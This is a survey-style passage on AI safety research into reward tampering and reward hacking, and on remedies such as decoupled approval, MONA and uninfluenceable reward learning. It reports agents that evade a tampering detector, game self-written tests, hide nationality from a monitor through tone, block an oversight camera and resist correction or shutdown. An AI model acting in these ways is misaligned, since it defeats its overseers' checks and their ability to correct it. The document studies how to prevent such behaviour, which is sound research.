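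REALab is an easier test than a real evaluator would be. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent can collect all the apples without noticing the blocks. When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. An assistant that talks to its evaluator, by contrast, can't avoid influencing her. The blocks also allow only simple tampering, such as shifting every rating by a constant. An agent can't use them to permanently raise the ratings of one particular action.

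### An agent that got past a tampering detector

A more obvious approach is to punish tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize tampering from labelled examples. They then trained a standard agent with a penalty that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%. The detector looked reliable at first, catching every episode with tampering when they tested it on a standard agent it hadn't encountered before.

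The agent that trained against the detector eventually tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. It learned to do this later in training than the standard agent learned to tamper, so developers who checked only the early stages could have concluded that the detector had solved the problem.

The detector did help the agent with secure rewards, which had no incentive to evade it, reducing tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

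With decoupled approval, as Shah points out, the evaluator only has to avoid rewarding tampering. She doesn't have to recognize it. If the assistant asks about overwriting the ratings file, she needs to see that this wouldn't make it a better assistant, even if she doesn't know that overwriting the file would corrupt the training data.

### What the evaluator has to know

The proofs assume accurate approval. In the experiment, the approval came from a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the same task with secure rewards. The network estimated how many points the agent could still earn after each possible action, and the rating was that estimate minus the average for all actions. Using an evaluator already trained on the task is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of tampering, but it doesn't show whether people could give such ratings.

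The network's estimates also assumed that the agent would act well afterwards. A manager might approve of an agent starting an ambitious rewrite of a program because an expert would finish it, even though this agent will give up halfway. Uesato and colleagues say that ratings should ideally reflect what the current agent would do next. The evaluator would then have to keep changing her ratings as the agent improved, and they expect people to find this unnatural.

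Decoupling makes the rater's job harder still, because she often has to rate an action that the agent never carried out. She can't look at the result, so she has to give foresight feedback, a rating based on her own predictions. Uesato and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help her. For instance, the agent she is training could assist her, or AI systems could debate the question in front of her.

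A human supervisor would find large actions easier to rate than small ones. She can say whether a robot should go to the kitchen, but she can hardly rate the current in one of its motors. However, a large action, such as "reorganize my files", may contain an entire plan to tamper with the feedback. Myopic optimization can't prevent this, because the agent needs only a single action, so decoupling is most useful for large actions.

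The number of ratings required is another obstacle. The decoupled agents trained for about 100 million steps, with a rating at each one. A person giving one rating a second without stopping would need more than three years to provide that many. Many runs levelled off much earlier, and Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, though those methods were not subject to the noise that tampering adds.

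Byrnes describes a similar problem for approval-directed agents in general. A powerful AI system might have to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model would have to stand in for the human evaluator, and its judgements might differ from hers. She may also be unable to judge a plan that relies on science she doesn't know, and a faithful imitation of her would have the same difficulty. Byrnes thinks human pride shows that the basic idea can work. Someone who admires a friend for his honesty may refuse to trick that friend into praising him, because he imagines what the friend would think of the trick. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this can lead to a safe design.

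Even with accurate and plentiful ratings, it would still be unclear how an agent's training generalizes. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns in one can change its behaviour in another. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent that had no incentive to tamper during training might still tamper in a situation it had never encountered.

### Tampering that favours itself

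The offset assumption fails if tampering raises the ratings of tampering in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing. Suppose tampering adds 10 to a rating only when the agent asks about tampering. Work always gets 1, while tampering gets 10 if the agent has just tampered and 0 if it hasn't. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering averages 5, so decoupled training reinforces it over work.

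If the agent tampers a fraction p of the time, the average rating for tampering is 10p. Training favours work as long as this is less than 1, so the agent must tamper less than 10% of the time. Below that level, training tends to make tampering rarer, which lowers its average rating further. Above it, tampering becomes more common and its rating rises. The outcome of training can therefore depend on how often the agent tampers at the start. Ordinary training lacks this protection because tampering receives a 10 every time, however rarely the agent does it.

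Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee may be provable when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, though they don't prove one. They think this might explain why the method worked in REALab, which doesn't fully satisfy the offset assumption. But how rare these actions must be depends on how much the agent can gain. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would have to tamper less than 0.1% of the time.

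Other violations of the assumption do less harm. Suppose tampering replaces the next rating with a 10, whatever the agent asked about. Work then averages 5.5 and tampering averages 5, so training still favours work, but by half as much as before. If the replacement is permanent, every later rating is 10 and the agent can't learn anything more.

Shah also argues that declining to reinforce tampering does not help if the tampering is irreversible and doing it once is already a disaster. REALab resets the blocks after every episode, so the agent can tamper, fail to benefit and go back to learning. He adds that a system that reasons about its actions in advance might never try tampering if it had no incentive to, but current systems mostly learn from experience.

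A change in what the evaluator wants is likely to be self-aggrandizing. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games, which makes her easier to satisfy. She would then give higher ratings to suggestions of more games, but probably not to a suggestion that she call her sister. Her habit would persist on days when the assistant didn't suggest a game, so a few suggestions could raise the ratings of games for a long time. Keeping such suggestions rare would therefore give less protection than in the example above.

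### Persuasive text

A language model's action is often a piece of text, and an evaluator has to read it to rate it. The evaluator can read a proposal to overwrite a file without the file being overwritten, but reading a persuasive argument may be enough to persuade them.

Suppose a model sends a user one reply and asks her to rate another. If the first reply flatters her and she then rates everything one point higher, the increase cancels out because it applies to every reply equally. If the first reply convinces her of something false, she will rate replies that repeat the falsehood higher and replies that correct it lower. The model draws both replies from the same policy, so a falsehood that is common in its replies will often appear in both, and decoupling protects her only while the falsehood is rare.

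Decoupled approval gives no protection if the rater is persuaded by the reply she is rating, because that reply raises its own rating regardless of which reply the model sent. If reading a manipulative reply always added 10 to its rating, an honest reply would get 1 and the manipulative one 10 under decoupled training, just as under ordinary training, however rarely the model produced manipulative replies.

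A separate rater who never saw the replies sent to the user would not be influenced by them, but she would still have to read the replies she rated, and those could mislead her. The question-answering model in the study by Wen and colleagues became better at getting people to accept wrong answers, and people could accept such an answer without anyone having acted on it. The rater could instead read a neutral summary of each reply, but someone would have to write it, and it might leave out whatever made the reply misleading.

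No test of decoupled approval on a language model seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *DeepInnovator* (2026) uses the word "decoupled" for a different arrangement, in which one model suggests improvements to a research idea and a separate reward model judges whether the revised version is better. This prevents the system from earning a higher score by pleasing the commenting model, but the reward model still scores the system's own text. The closest experiments with language models are in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), where steps are approved before their outcomes are known, but the action rated is the same one the model takes.

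## MONA, which approves steps before their outcomes are known

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) in January 2025. It combines myopic optimization with approval that an evaluator gives each step without seeing how it turns out.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. It is multi-step if the high score depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a student might persuade the school to set an easy exam and then pass it, whereas flattering the marker in an essay takes only one step. Multi-step hacks are often harder to notice, because an early step can weaken the checks on later ones or lead to situations the evaluator has never seen.

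### The term that disappears

At the first step of a task, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

r(s₁, a₁) + E[γ · r(s₂, a₂) + γ² · r(s₃, a₃) + …]

Here r is the score for taking action a in state s, E is an expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later scores count for less. MONA instead maximizes

r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁)

where A is the evaluator's approval. The bracket containing all the later scores has gone, and the same happens at every later step. In practice, developers can record complete runs as usual, cut them into single steps, add the approval to each step's score, and apply a standard policy-gradient update to the pieces.

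The agent can still learn long plans, because approval already counts the benefits that the evaluator expects later.

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that has to make money using a computer and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. Its developers scan outgoing code and penalize the agent when the scanner finds something malicious. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Suppose compressing the code carries an effort penalty of 0.1 points and lets the agent earn 5 points later. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the compression with 4.9 points. MONA credits it with −0.1 plus the evaluator's approval, which is zero if she sees no use for it. As with decoupled approval, the evaluator doesn't have to recognize the trick to avoid reinforcing it.

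The causal diagram for a MONA step has arrows from the action to its immediate score and its approval, but no path through later states to anything the step is trained on. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that the agent has no control incentive over later states and scores, though it still has one over the approval.

Rating individual steps is not enough for this. Process supervision, a common training method, also scores each step, but developers often add up the scores over a whole run, so an agent can raise its total by using one step to make later steps look better. RLHF for chatbots is often closer to MONA, because people rate one reply at a time.

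Short-sighted training can still produce a strong agent. A chess player who could judge every position perfectly would only have to look one move ahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if A is the score that an optimal agent would earn after the step. If A is instead the score that some expert would earn after the step, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every state, and it can do better. Both results assume perfect optimization and exact approval.

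### Agents that write their own tests

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on tasks with two steps. In all three experiments, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same feedback. They differed only in whether later scores counted towards earlier steps.

The first task represents delegated oversight, where people rely on an AI system to help define how they check its work. The agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, and then writes a program. A separate copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they cover the difficult cases. The program's score is mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, with a penalty for long code. Farquhar and colleagues measured real quality with better tests that the agent never saw. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted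 it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents on their own tests but higher on the hidden tests, which measure whether the programs work.

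The MONA agent also tried easy tests during training. In the first step, ten copies of an easy test score about as well as ten varied tests. The extra reward for easy tests therefore comes almost entirely from the second step, and MONA doesn't pass that reward back to the first.

### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

The second task concerns encoded reasoning, where an agent hides information in text that looks innocent. The agent must summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitoring model penalizes summaries that mention or hint at it. The agent then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. In the invented data, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones is always correct. Deciding by whether an applicant's income exceeds her expenses gives the correct answer 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one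 −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, while its average monitoring penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the agent praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh but warned that she had "very little disposable income" when she was listed as English. Switching only the nationality, which left the correct answer unchanged, greatly reduced the agent's score.

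The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality made no difference. Its accuracy was therefore about 70% instead of nearly 100%, a loss the designers intended. Each method had five runs.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, which made a hidden signal easier to learn. Developers therefore can't rule out encoded reasoning just by keeping monitors out of training.

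The team also tested whether this was a multi-step hack by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy exploited the ordinary agent's summaries fairly well, because their tone would influence almost any reader. Later, the agent decoded its own summaries better than the copy did, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

### A camera the agent can block

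In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent has up to 50 steps to push boxes into a hole on a 4 × 4 grid. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But it can block the camera's view with one box, deliver the other, and then deliver the first as well.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that delivers one box as intended. With a long planning horizon, the ordinary agent learned to block the camera and deliver a second box, while the MONA agent delivered only one. Before the penalty for moves, the MONA agent earned 1 point and the ordinary agent earned 2. The designers' intended measure subtracts a point for the second box, so on that measure the MONA agent earned 1 and the ordinary agent earned 0.

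DeepMind researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network, averaging ten trials of each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from DeepMind's released results. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA had worked only because its agent never discovered that it could block the camera. They started training with an agent that always did so, and MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

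The quality of the approval mattered more for competence. Adding random noise to it made the fully myopic agent less reliable at completing the task. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead restored its performance without bringing back the hack. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task.

A fourth setting was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried out signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show that they could pay a lot. But they settled into normal competitive bidding, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

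The three successful experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, since they changed little except how training assigned credit. They are weaker evidence of how much performance MONA sacrifices in normal use, because Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks where ordinary training would lead to reward hacking, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps. Ordinary training would probably do better than MONA on a long task whose score accurately measures the intended goal.

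### Hacks that MONA still rewards

MONA still rewards any hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long code, not MONA, removed the incentive to do this. A chatbot that agrees with its user's mistaken beliefs also hacks its reward in a single step.

An agent can also persuade its evaluator within a single step. Developers may let the agent explain why its proposed step is useful, which helps an evaluator who wouldn't otherwise see why. But the agent then gets more reward for a more convincing explanation, whether or not it is true. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), expects such explanations to become more elaborate and gradually turn into manipulation, with outright disinformation where evaluators can't check the facts. He still considers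 this much less dangerous than training an agent to manipulate people into helping it escape.

MONA also passes the evaluator's mistakes on to the agent. If she believes that compressing code is always good practice, she will approve of compressing the ransomware. Some mistakes are easy to recover from. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's inventors, gives the example of an evaluator who approves of clicking "Menu" on a restaurant's website when the agent should be booking a table. She can then approve of going back. But a series of steps that each look sensible could end in a serious hack, which she may not get a chance to correct.

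The agent can regain influence over its evaluation if approval depends on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues judged loan summaries by giving them to an untrained model and scoring that model's decisions. The agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the hint affected the untrained model's decision. Although the agent was still myopic, its approval now included the payoff from the hack.

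An evaluator can avoid this by judging each step by how much it would help her finish the task herself. That is very safe, but it rules out plans she couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that she predict how useful the step will be to the agent, without watching what it does next. They warn against using a market to make the prediction without further checks. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, so the evaluator would reward a hack she didn't understand. At the other extreme, she could let the agent finish the task and use its final score as the approval, which would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

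The same problem can arise slowly if the evaluator learns from past outcomes. Suppose she notices that gloomy summaries tend to come before correct rejections, and starts to approve of gloomy summaries. The next round of training will then teach the agent to write them, even though no rating used the outcome of the step it rated. In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' post about MONA, a commenter proposed training a trusted, weaker model on outcomes and training a stronger model only on the weaker model's approval. Someone replied that the weaker model would learn to accept whatever the stronger one suggested. But an evaluator who never learns from outcomes will repeat her mistakes.

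Removing an agent's incentive to pursue a goal doesn't guarantee that it lacks the goal. Byrnes points out that evaluators' ratings depend partly on what they expect to happen. An agent that came to care about the future might therefore earn good ratings throughout training, and then act on that goal in an unfamiliar situation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this could happen, although MONA does nothing to encourage it.

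### When the cost is worth paying

In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not have found this move, known as Move 37, because an evaluator would not have seen its value in advance. In Go, missing such a move would have no compensating benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. When the score is unreliable, however, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or just exploits a flaw in the score.

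The MONA paper recommends the method when developers trust neither the final score nor their own ability to judge the agent's plans, especially if even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. It compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

In 2025, MONA's creators did not think current systems needed it, and advised developers to try better monitoring first. Serious reward hacking was rare then, according to the discussion of their post. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that AI agents now often cheat on automated tests and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This strengthens the case for changing how developers train agents, but MONA would address only part of the problem, because an agent can often hard-code the answers to a test in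 a single step.

### Choosing the size of a step

A step might be one reply in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as evaluators can judge accurately, but well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable harm, so a weak agent could take long steps while a very capable one might need uncomfortably short ones. Shah suggests that a step for an agent that uses a computer could cover perhaps 100 clicks and similar actions. He would also let the evaluator see the immediate result, which he thinks is safe and would prevent many simple errors.

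Developers can also keep the steps small and let training count a few future scores before adding the approval. A longer horizon usually improves performance but also makes hacks easier to learn. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the horizon could safely be longer when the hack required more boxes. But developers won't know how many steps an unknown hack needs. A longer horizon can also hurt performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

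Byrnes agrees that the approach solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding harmful plans, but he expects it to severely limit what the agent can do on long projects, possibly so much that it achieves nothing important. He imagines an AI system designing an airplane that proposes emailing a supplier to ask how it tempers its steel bolts. To reward this properly, an evaluator would have to recognize it as the one useful proposal among 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look similar, which might require redoing much of the project.

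Gathering information is also hard to evaluate. If the system proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the evaluator can't tell whether it really is unsure, so she can reward only requests that seem useful to her. Byrnes warns that his argument assumes future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a human brain does, and may not apply to language models.

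The loan experiment gives a partial answer. The monitor was an untrained copy of the agent's model, yet the MONA agent improved with training, so it was not limited to what its evaluator could already do. But the agent also received a true score for each decision and never had to manage a long project. For longer tasks, one participant in the discussion of MONA suggests having AI systems debate which of two next steps is better until a human judge decides. This would give the judge more context, as long as the debaters don't mislead her too.

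### Learned approval and long-running agents

The Camera Dropbox experiments used approval calculated from a correct policy, which developers wouldn't have for a real task. Heath replaced it with learned approval. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the rating was the difference between their predictions.

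| Training method | Training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | About 1 million | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | About 1 million | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned version never hacked, but it also rarely completed the task, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The learned version's training was also hundreds of times shorter, and most settings had only one run, so the result doesn't establish whether more training would make learned approval useful or bring back the hack.

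As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of MONA on language agents that run for many steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work with language models, and the core team has since moved on to other projects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents and notes that rewards based only on final outcomes leave the intermediate steps unconstrained.

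Other work suggests that feedback on intermediate steps can improve performance on long tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small language model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. When training treated each run as a whole, the model succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps but only 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. Giving credit for milestones produced relative gains that rose from 26.2% to 73.6% as tasks became longer. The paper did not test MONA.

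Whether feedback on individual steps is safe depends on where it comes from. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight to work out how much each action contributed to the outcome of a long run. MONA rules out step scores of this kind, because a step that set up a successful hack would get credit for the result.

Caleb Biddulph, who worked on MONA, has since studied a different approach with Carroll, which improves a model's score by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights (*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, 2026). The optimized instructions often describe the hack in plain language, and deleting those passages improves the model's behaviour while keeping its legitimate gains. Someone still has to recognize the hack in the instructions, whereas MONA is meant to work even when nobody would recognize the hack.

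## Reward functions that the agent's actions cannot change

Under MONA, an agent gets no credit for good long-term results unless its evaluator foresees them. Designers can instead let a reinforcement learner plan far ahead and judge the results by a reward function that its actions can't change. They may write this function by hand or have the agent learn it from people.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

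Everitt and colleagues use a simulated grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Rocks and diamonds each have their own reward, and the agent can switch either reward between −1 and +1 by standing on a certain tile. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, she corrects the reward function.

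At time k, an ordinary agent maximizes the total reward it expects to receive later:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), summed over all t > k

Here S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function at that time. The agent can influence both, so it gets the most reward by setting both to +1.

Current-reward-function optimization changes one subscript:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), summed over all t > k

The agent simulates the outcome of each plan and scores every future state with the reward function it has when it chooses. Changing the reward function doesn't raise a plan's score, because the agent doesn't use the changed function to calculate it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this rule for hypothetical programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

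Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent whose owners can send it a new reward function through a terminal. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal itself to enter a reward function that returns 10^10000 whatever happens. An ordinary agent would enter the new function, and would fight the people guarding the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. An agent that scores the future with its current reward function gains nothing from the new one, so it makes the 10 paperclips.

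### Planning for a later correction, or ignoring it

When someone changes the reward function of such an agent, the agent may undo its own work. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the design by whether the agent accounts for such reversals when it plans.

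An agent that plans for later changes to its reward function will resist correction. It predicts that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds from then on, which scores badly under its current function, so it avoids her and gathers rocks. Two earlier works prove versions of this result for agents with a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function here. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard shows that an agent won't choose to modify its utility function if it uses its current one to evaluate the future consequences. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) adds that the agent must be able to predict the effects of a modification.

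An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as if it will always pursue the current one. It expects to gather rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to avoid her. It walks past her on its way, she corrects it, and it then gathers diamonds. In the causal diagram, no path leads from an action through a later reward function to the current score.

Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The second version is clearly better for correction by human feedback, but it only makes the agent indifferent to correction. The agent would have no reason to go and find a user who was out of the way, or to keep the means of correction working. Holtman points out that an agent that makes paperclips might take its own terminal apart for scrap metal, and suggests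 putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper metal nearby. The problem is harder if the agent could get more paperclips by threatening people, because it might first block anything they could use to stop it.

The guarantee also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or systems could inspect the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent would cooperate.

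The second version derives from earlier work on interruptible agents, which Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticises for needing a model of the world that leaves out the agent itself or the shutdown signal. Hudson instead lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, and rewards each action as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. Suppose an agent can take a direct route on which it may receive a shutdown request, or first make a detour to disable such requests. The direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 9. Under the original goal, the best choice is to take the direct route and refuse. Under the new goal, taking the direct route and accepting is worth 10 + δ, more than any other choice. The agent pursues this reward one step at a time, as in MONA, but the long-term value comes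 from its own prediction instead of a person's approval. The method discourages the agent only from ways of blocking updates that reduce its reward, so developers would have to make sure that all of them do.

### A version for agents that learn by trial and error

Current-reward-function optimization assumes an agent that can simulate the future and already has an explicit reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts it to agents that learn from experience. The agent learns a model of its reward from experience that contains no reward hacking. Whenever a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with its current model and discards the experience if learning from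 it would lower the score.

In their version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a switch makes each rock appear to give a reward of 10 instead of −1. Ordinary learners exploited this and similar flaws in seven simulated tasks. Averaged over ten runs, the new method did about as well in all seven as an agent trained on the true reward. Simply freezing the reward model did equally well in five of the tasks, so much of the protection came from the clean starting data. In one task that the researchers examined closely, the method gave no protection without this data, but 300 steps of training on it were enough.

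Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method can entrench bad preferences if the first reward model is wrong. The method would not help an agent in a boat-racing game that had learned to value collecting boosts over finishing the course. The acceptance rule also can't distinguish a hack from a genuine correction. If the user really started to want rocks, learning this would lower the agent's score by its current standard, so the agent would discard the evidence.

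### How an agent can rig what it learns

If developers don't know the right reward function, they may have an agent learn it from people while doing its task. The agent's actions then determine both what it achieves and what evidence it gets about its goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) studies when this lets an agent choose its own goal.

They describe a learning process by P(R | h), the probability it assigns to each candidate reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses a policy π to maximize

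V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

This formula scores each history with the reward functions that the agent would have learned by the end of it. The agent can therefore raise V either by doing well at a goal or by learning a goal that is easy to do well at.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function but only 1 under the doctor one, because success as a banker comes more easily. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking the mother gives 10 and asking the father gives 1. The child learns nothing by asking, and the choice of which parent to ask in effect determines the career.

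A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by how likely the agent is to end up with each. In this example, the average is entirely "banker" under one policy and entirely "doctor" under the other.

Now suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1 point, whichever career the child ends up with. Asking the father is then 1 point better under both reward functions. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. An agent can thus knowingly choose a policy that is worse under every candidate reward function.

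Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a process isn't riggable, the best policy under it never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that for any riggable process, some other set of candidate reward functions would lead the agent to make one, even with the structure of the learning process unchanged. A riggable process may therefore look harmless only because of the particular rewards involved.

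Making a process unriggable is not enough, because an agent may still swap equally likely outcomes. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays chess as white or black, with one reward function for a win by white and another for a win by black. The agent is supposed to be rewarded for winning, but before the toss it can press a switch that exchanges the reward functions and not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so their average doesn't change. The agent presses the switch anyway, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

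### Making the reward function a fact about the world

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent's actions can't affect. Let μ be one of the possible worlds the agent might be in, including how people in that world would answer each question. For an uninfluenceable process, there is a fixed rule P(R | μ) that assigns reward functions to worlds, and the agent's beliefs satisfy

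P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The agent's history changes only its estimate of which world it is in. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favour, asking either one reveals which world the child is in. Choosing whom to ask can't change the answer, so the child gains nothing by steering the process.

An instruction to pursue whatever goal someone put in an envelope an hour ago is also uninfluenceable. If the instruction instead refers to whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it is riggable, because the agent can write that goal itself.

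This property keeps the agent from changing the standard but doesn't make the standard good. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of possible worlds. The equivalent process may contain strange reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. So an agent could behave as badly as the chess player and still have a formally uninfluenceable goal.

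One way to build an uninfluenceable process is to treat what people say as evidence about a hidden, fixed reward function and update the agent's beliefs about it by Bayes' rule. Everitt and colleagues note that designers then have to specify how people's statements depend on what those people want. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. If the designers assume that people act more or less rationally, the agent will also misinterpret statements it has distorted.

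### What people would have said

A third instruction about the envelope is to pursue the goal someone would have written in it if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but this tells it nothing about what the other message would have been. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They choose a default policy π₀ and define

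P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

For each possible world, this formula gives the reward function the agent would have learned by following the default policy. The agent then looks for the policy that does best by that reward function, even if it is quite different from the default policy.

Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a graph with two copies of the world, like the one for the counterfactual oracle. In the real copy, the agent's actions affect the state of the world and what people say. In the other copy, the default policy acts, people respond, and their responses determine the reward function. The score depends on the real state and on the reward function from the other copy. This cuts the path from the agent's action through people's statements and the reward function to the score. (Path-specific objectives, which ignore gains made by changing people, generalize this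 kind of cut.)

Because the agent can learn from people's real statements and act on what it learns, it still has an incentive to make those statements more informative about what people would have said under the default policy. It might do this by asking clear questions, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might also interrogate people by force.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a small grid with money to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career. The table compares an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, both scored by the mother's answer.

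| What the agent knows about the parents | Ordinary learner | True reward | Counterfactual learner | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
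| They agree, but either answer is possible | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing it makes "banker" its official goal. In the second, it avoids asking because, until someone answers, it counts the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the money is worth 5 to it. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although he may disagree with the mother. These are tiny simulations in which the agent knows how likely each answer is, so they illustrate the theory but don't show that the method would work with real people.

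### The costs of a protected standard

The agent has to predict what people would have said if it had followed a default policy. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is possible if people form their judgements in the same stable way whether or not the agent follows that policy, and the agent can learn how they do it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because for each plan the agent has to predict what would happen, infer what people want, simulate their responses to the default policy, and score the plan by the result. Errors should matter more the longer an agent runs, since the real world drifts further from the simulated one.

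Designers must also choose the default policy, and this choice can determine whose judgement counts. In the grid experiment, a default of walking to the father would have made his answer correct by definition. The default should influence people as little as possible but still draw out what they want, and a policy of doing nothing may give them no reason to say anything useful.

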